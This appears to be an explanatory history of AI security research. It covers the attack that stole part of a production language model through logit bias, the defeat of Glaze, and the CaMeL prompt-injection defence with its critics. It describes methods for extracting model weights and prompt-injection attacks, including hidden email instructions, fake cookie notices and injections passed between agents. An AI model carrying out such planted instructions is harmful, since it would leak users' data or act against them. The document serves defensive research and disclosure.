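Here $p$ is the prompt, and $g(p)$ is the output of all the earlier layers, a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's *hidden dimension*, or width. The matrix $W$ has $h$ columns and one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $z$ is the list of $l$ logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the open Llama models of the time had widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

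Every output $z$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$, with the numbers in $g(p)$ as the weights. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a width of two. Its outputs are points in three-dimensional space, but they all lie on one plane because each is a weighted sum of the same two columns. An outsider who plotted enough outputs would see the plane and conclude that the width was two. In the same way, the outputs of a real model fill only $h$ of the $l$ available dimensions.

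To find $h$, the attacker sends $n$ random prompts, with $n$ larger than $h$, and makes the outputs the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = W H$, where the columns of $H$ are $g(p_1), \dots, g(p_n)$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its columns point. Since $W$ has only $h$ columns, the rank of $Q$ can't exceed $h$, and in practice it almost always equals $h$.

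Rounding errors slightly obscure the rank of $Q$, so the team looked at its singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread in each direction. The team tested the method on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Each new output added a new direction up to 2,048 prompts, after which the number of large singular values stopped growing. The singular values dropped most sharply after the 2,047th, one short of the true width, because a normalisation step in the model removes one dimension.

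The same calculation very nearly gives $W$ itself. It produces a matrix $\tilde{W} = W G$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. More queries won't reveal $G$, because

$$W \cdot g(p) = (W G) \cdot (G^{-1} g(p))$$

A model with $WG$ as its last layer and its earlier layers adjusted to match would therefore give exactly the same answers. This is what it means to recover $W$ only up to a linear transformation.

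The method can't recover the layers before $W$. It depends on the last step being linear, but the output of any earlier layer passes through nonlinear functions before reaching the logits. The team saw no obvious way around this.

### What the attack cost

None of the production models that the team knew of showed customers the full list of logits. But OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often. With a large bias $B$, an attacker could push any four tokens into the top five, next to the model's normal first choice $R$. For each of the four tokens $i$,

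$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

where $y$ is the log-probability that the interface reports. Going through the vocabulary four tokens at a time gives all the logits relative to $R$. With 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the width alone is much cheaper, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than $h$ tokens.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
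|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper's summary gives a cost of under $2,000 for extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo, but this applies only to the "instruct" version. The team extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and did not extract the newer models' weights for security reasons. The team said the layer has no immediate practical use. But the layer's width is a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google were keeping secret.

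### Permission before the attack

The team described the history in a web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). It had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when it realised the method would work on models like ChatGPT. It built a proof of concept in November. In December it notified every service it knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that weren't. It got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. After 90 days Google changed its interface, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. The team published later that month.

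Both companies restricted queries that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. The attack still works without log-probabilities, but it costs about ten times as much. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack didn't work on its models.

OpenAI was much more closely involved than in the ChatGPT disclosure a few months earlier. One of the fourteen authors, Eric Wallace, worked there, while nine worked at Google DeepMind. OpenAI helped the team check its results against the real models. At OpenAI's request, the paper leaves out the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. It gives the widths of the other three models because OpenAI had since retired them.

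Google's PaLM 2 was also vulnerable, but the team, made up mostly of Google employees, published measurements for only five production models, all of them OpenAI's. The team said these were the only ones it could get advance permission to attack.

### The same flaw, found independently

While OpenAI was still preparing its fix, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) at the University of Southern California were using the same flaw. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th, which gave an upper limit on the model's width, since faulty outputs would push this number up. Designers usually choose a power of two, so the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096. Carlini's team had the exact figure for a slightly earlier version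 of the model but had agreed not to publish it.

Finlayson and colleagues don't mention warning OpenAI in advance. They preferred to see the leak as a feature, because customers could use a model's outputs as a fingerprint to check whether a company had quietly changed its model or was selling somebody else's open model as its own. They thought revealing the width alone would do OpenAI little harm, since it wouldn't help rivals improve their own models, and they saw no need for companies to change their interfaces.

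The second discovery weakens the case for withholding the number. OpenAI's agreement covered only one of the two groups, and anyone else who found the flaw before March could have measured the width too. Asking permission probably helped mainly with accuracy, because Carlini's team could check its answer, while the Californian researchers had to guess.

### Pictures already posted

OpenAI could protect its models by changing the interface, but some fixes come too late for people who have already relied on a broken defence. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture before an artist posts it, so that an image generator trained on the picture learns the wrong style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), a team including Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr defeated Glaze and two similar tools by adding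 random noise to the pictures and then running them through an AI upscaler. For the typical artist, viewers preferred the resulting imitations to ones made from unprotected art about 40% of the time, where 50% would mean that Glaze gave no protection. The team warned the tools' makers before publication, and Glaze's developers released a more resistant version. Hönig and colleagues pointed out that the new version didn't protect pictures already online, and that a false sense of security might lead artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

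The Glaze developers thanked the researchers for the warning and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version, but found that the attack often spoiled faces and textured art. They rejected what they took to be the paper's message, that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all", and compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them. The comparison works for new pictures, and artists can treat their old ones again, as the developers suggest, but they can't change copies other people have saved.

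## CaMeL and the collaboration after Carlini left Google

In March 2025, researchers from SPY Lab and Google proposed CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that doesn't depend on the language model detecting the attack. Its authors included Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years breaking other people's defences. An AI agent that can send email and move money needs better protection than a spam filter offers, because an attacker can plant any number of hidden instructions and needs only one to work.

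A month earlier, Carlini and Tramèr had both sounded pessimistic about defending language models at all. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, argued that older problems, such as adversarial examples for image classifiers, had at least been precisely defined. An attack on a chatbot, by contrast, succeeds if the output is "harmful", which nobody has defined formally, and the attacker may send any text. Gradients help less with text, so people still found the best attacks by hand. Companies also updated their models without notice, which made results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues saw "little hope" of building defences on principled foundations. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026 under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

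They advised researchers who wanted scientific progress to choose narrower problems they could define exactly. CaMeL takes roughly this approach. It only limits what an agent can do when malicious text misleads its model, and does not try to prevent the model from being misled.

### Sending Bob a document

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so an instruction hidden in the notes can redirect it. In CaMeL, a *privileged* model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program, something like this:

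```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The second and third lines call a *quarantined* model, which reads the notes but has no tools. It can only return a value, which CaMeL's interpreter (the software that runs the program line by line) stores under a name. If the notes contain an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the order may mislead the quarantined model, but the inbox won't be forwarded because no line in the program does that.

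Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. Under this pattern, an attacker who can edit the notes can still replace Bob's address, and the program then runs exactly as planned but sends the document to the attacker. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had not known of this flaw until he read the CaMeL paper.

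CaMeL closes the hole with *capabilities*, which are tags that the interpreter attaches to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags, so `address` inherits the tags on `notes`. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. A policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. The planted address gets through the first four lines, but the check before `send_email` stops it, and the system can then refuse or ask the user.

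The interpreter does not detect that the address is false. If Bob's real address comes from the same notes, it carries the same tag, and the user has to answer the same question unless Bob is already a trusted contact.

### Scores on AgentDojo

The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a SPY Lab benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had built with four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. AgentDojo had 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending the user's money to a particular account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 security tests. The benchmark checks outcomes with ordinary code, for example by looking at whether the money moved, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a language model used as the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues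 also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection fooled them.

The revised CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, reports that the system solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version reported 67%, and the revision used newer models. The privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data, so its programming ability makes a large difference. CaMeL also needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, quotes these figures from the CaMeL team. Kairos itself adds about 18% when there is no attack.

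Other researchers have had less success with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running the released code on all of AgentDojo's original tests. None of the 629 attacks worked, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. In a rerun of the banking tasks for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts with its policies switched on. Switching them off roughly doubled the success rate but let some injections through. Both papers promote systems that compete with CaMeL, and SecureClaw's researchers had to adapt the code to their setup, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. Still, the 77% looks like what CaMeL's designers could achieve with a strong model, and other users may not match it.

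CaMeL's perfect record against AgentDojo's attacks is less impressive than it looks, because a simple filter matched it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put a second language model between the agent and its tools and asked it to delete anything suspicious from the tools' outputs. With GPT-4o, the filter stopped every attack and the agent solved 74% of the tasks, compared with CaMeL's published figure of 54%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and published stronger ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), which Carlini and Tramèr helped write, found that most of the defences it tested failed against adaptive attacks.

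The better argument for CaMeL is its design. A filter has to recognise each attack, and a cleverly worded one may get past it. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the program without reading the meeting notes, so no wording in the notes can add a line to it. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and noted that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since attackers look for the remaining 1%. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought CaMeL seemed like "an important advance" (Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*).

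### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL's strongest guarantee is *control-flow integrity*, which means the program written from the user's request fixes which tools may run, in what order and under what conditions. Protecting the data that passes through those tools depends on policies that somebody has to write and keep up to date. The CaMeL team listed this as a limitation and said that prompt injection was not fully solved.

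A strict policy also requires the user to approve more actions. People who have to approve dozens of harmless emails may stop reading the requests and approve a harmful one. Willison was nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and admitted that he had trouble with them himself after two decades of working on application security.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an early reply, named three further gaps. First, CaMeL trusts the user's initial request completely, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text passes it to the privileged model. Second, a program's behaviour can leak information through side channels. If a program makes one web request for each unread message, the website's owner can count the requests and learn how many unread messages there are, although no request contains that number. Third, an attacker can manipulate the output.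 If somebody changes the date of the next meeting in the meeting notes and a user asks for a summary, the quarantined model will repeat the wrong date, and no policy will block it because the agent has taken no forbidden action.

The word "provable" is also open to question because, as *The LLMbda Calculus* points out, CaMeL has no formal definition of its rules for tracking data. The rules exist only as Python code, which is hard to audit, and the paper reports tags spreading in ways its researchers hadn't expected. The argument that untrusted text can't add steps to the program doesn't depend on those tags, but the protection against a planted address does.

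### Screens, teams of agents and Chrome

CaMeL's privileged model can plan without seeing what the tools return because AgentDojo's tools are predictable. For example, `send_email` always sends an email. Planning is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, since a click at the same spot might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, working with Tramèr and CaMeL's second author, Ilia Shumailov. They had the planner write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee. The average program grew from 52 lines to 213, and from about 4 branches to 40. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary ones.

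The attacker still couldn't add new actions, but could influence which branch the program took. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Many programs begin by closing any cookie notice, so an attacker can place an advert that looks like one. The model that reads the screen identifies the advert as a cookie notice, the program clicks on it as planned, and the click opens the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies are little help here, because a policy can't determine what a click means without information about what is on the screen.

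Running several agents together creates a different problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL, without policies. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled the text safely. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the extra email to its program.

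The team's fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On the team's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies, and never with the fix. The 0.2% is an average over many attacks, and an attacker who knew about the gap would target it. The fix made agents less useful, but only modestly so with the strongest models.

CaMeLoT, by researchers in Edinburgh and Norway, checks the whole program before any of it runs. Suppose a company requires approval before its security agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends an explanation to the privileged model, which tries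 again. The map includes some paths that could never happen, so CaMeLoT may reject safe programs.

Google has adopted a looser version of CaMeL's approach in Chrome. Google says the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks the actions the browser's agent proposes. Google Cloud describes the critic as isolated and highly trusted. But the agent's main planning model still reads web pages before deciding what to do next, which CaMeL's privileged model never does. Chrome therefore depends on the critic's checks being correct and lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

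### Who built it

CaMeL's first author was Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr's PhD student, who did the work as a student researcher at Google and now works at AI Sequrity Company. The coauthors from Google included Shumailov, Carlini, Jamie Hayes and Andreas Terzis, and Tramèr was the last author. CaMeL exposed no flaw in a company's product, so the team had no vendor to warn.

Willison credited the paper to Google DeepMind. Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* credits "Florian Tramèr and collaborators" and doesn't mention Google. The foundation paid for researchers' time and computing, and Tramèr said its questions during the grant application helped him think about the problem.

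### Why Carlini left

Carlini announced his move to Anthropic on 5 March 2025, shortly before the CaMeL paper came out. He said DeepMind's leaders didn't share two of his beliefs about publication. He thought research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. He also thought scientific papers should be written for scientists, without public relations gloss or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". The second belief recalls his fight with Google's lawyers over the GPT-2 paper four years earlier.

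Carlini wrote that approval to publish had become considerably harder to get over the years, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He blamed only DeepMind's leadership, and said his colleagues and day-to-day managers were "fantastic" and had supported him in every way possible. He kept the details of his complaints private.

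Carlini had also considered founding a security nonprofit or applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly to influence the design of leading models before their release. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from the founders to junior researchers, and they had told him that the company treats safety work as publishable research but keeps its methods for training better models private. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He said that he didn't trust Anthropic completely, and he committed to only a year.

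Less than a month later, on 1 April, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers often had to convince several members of staff before publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind now releasing the papers on the transformer, the Google invention behind today's language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad.

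*Shifting Tides*, a summary of the story, reports that DeepMind had also stopped a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. DeepMind responded that it publishes such work under a responsible disclosure policy. The team's handling of its 2023 ChatGPT study supports this. But if Carlini got papers published only by pushing past the rules, those papers are weak evidence of what the rules allowed.

### Still writing together

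Carlini kept working with Tramèr after leaving Google. In May 2025 they released *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* with six others, including Debenedetti, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski. It argues that language models could make it profitable to tailor cyberattacks to individual victims by automating the search for whatever makes each person vulnerable. ML Anthology's *Debenedetti, Edoardo* lists two more of their joint papers at 2025 conferences. One is the benchmark for AI agents that break defences. The other, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studies how much training text a model repeats when nobody is attacking it, a question the extraction studies had left open.

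By 2026, Javier Rando had left SPY Lab to join Carlini at Anthropic, while Tramèr and Jie Zhang remained at ETH Zurich. CaMeL's first two authors, Debenedetti and Shumailov, were both at AI Sequrity Company, a startup that builds secure agents from the same two-model design. Shumailov had joined from Google, and Debenedetti was working there as a research scientist while finishing his PhD. It was the second company to draw on the lab's prompt injection research, after Invariant Labs.

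Carlini and Tramèr had at least two joint papers at conferences in 2026, CaMeL and the paper on the lack of progress in their field. Both dated from early 2025, around the time of Carlini's move, so they are weak evidence of how much new work the two were starting. Tramèr's follow-up to CaMeL for agents that use computers had coauthors from Cambridge, Toronto and AI Sequrity Company, but none from Google or Anthropic.
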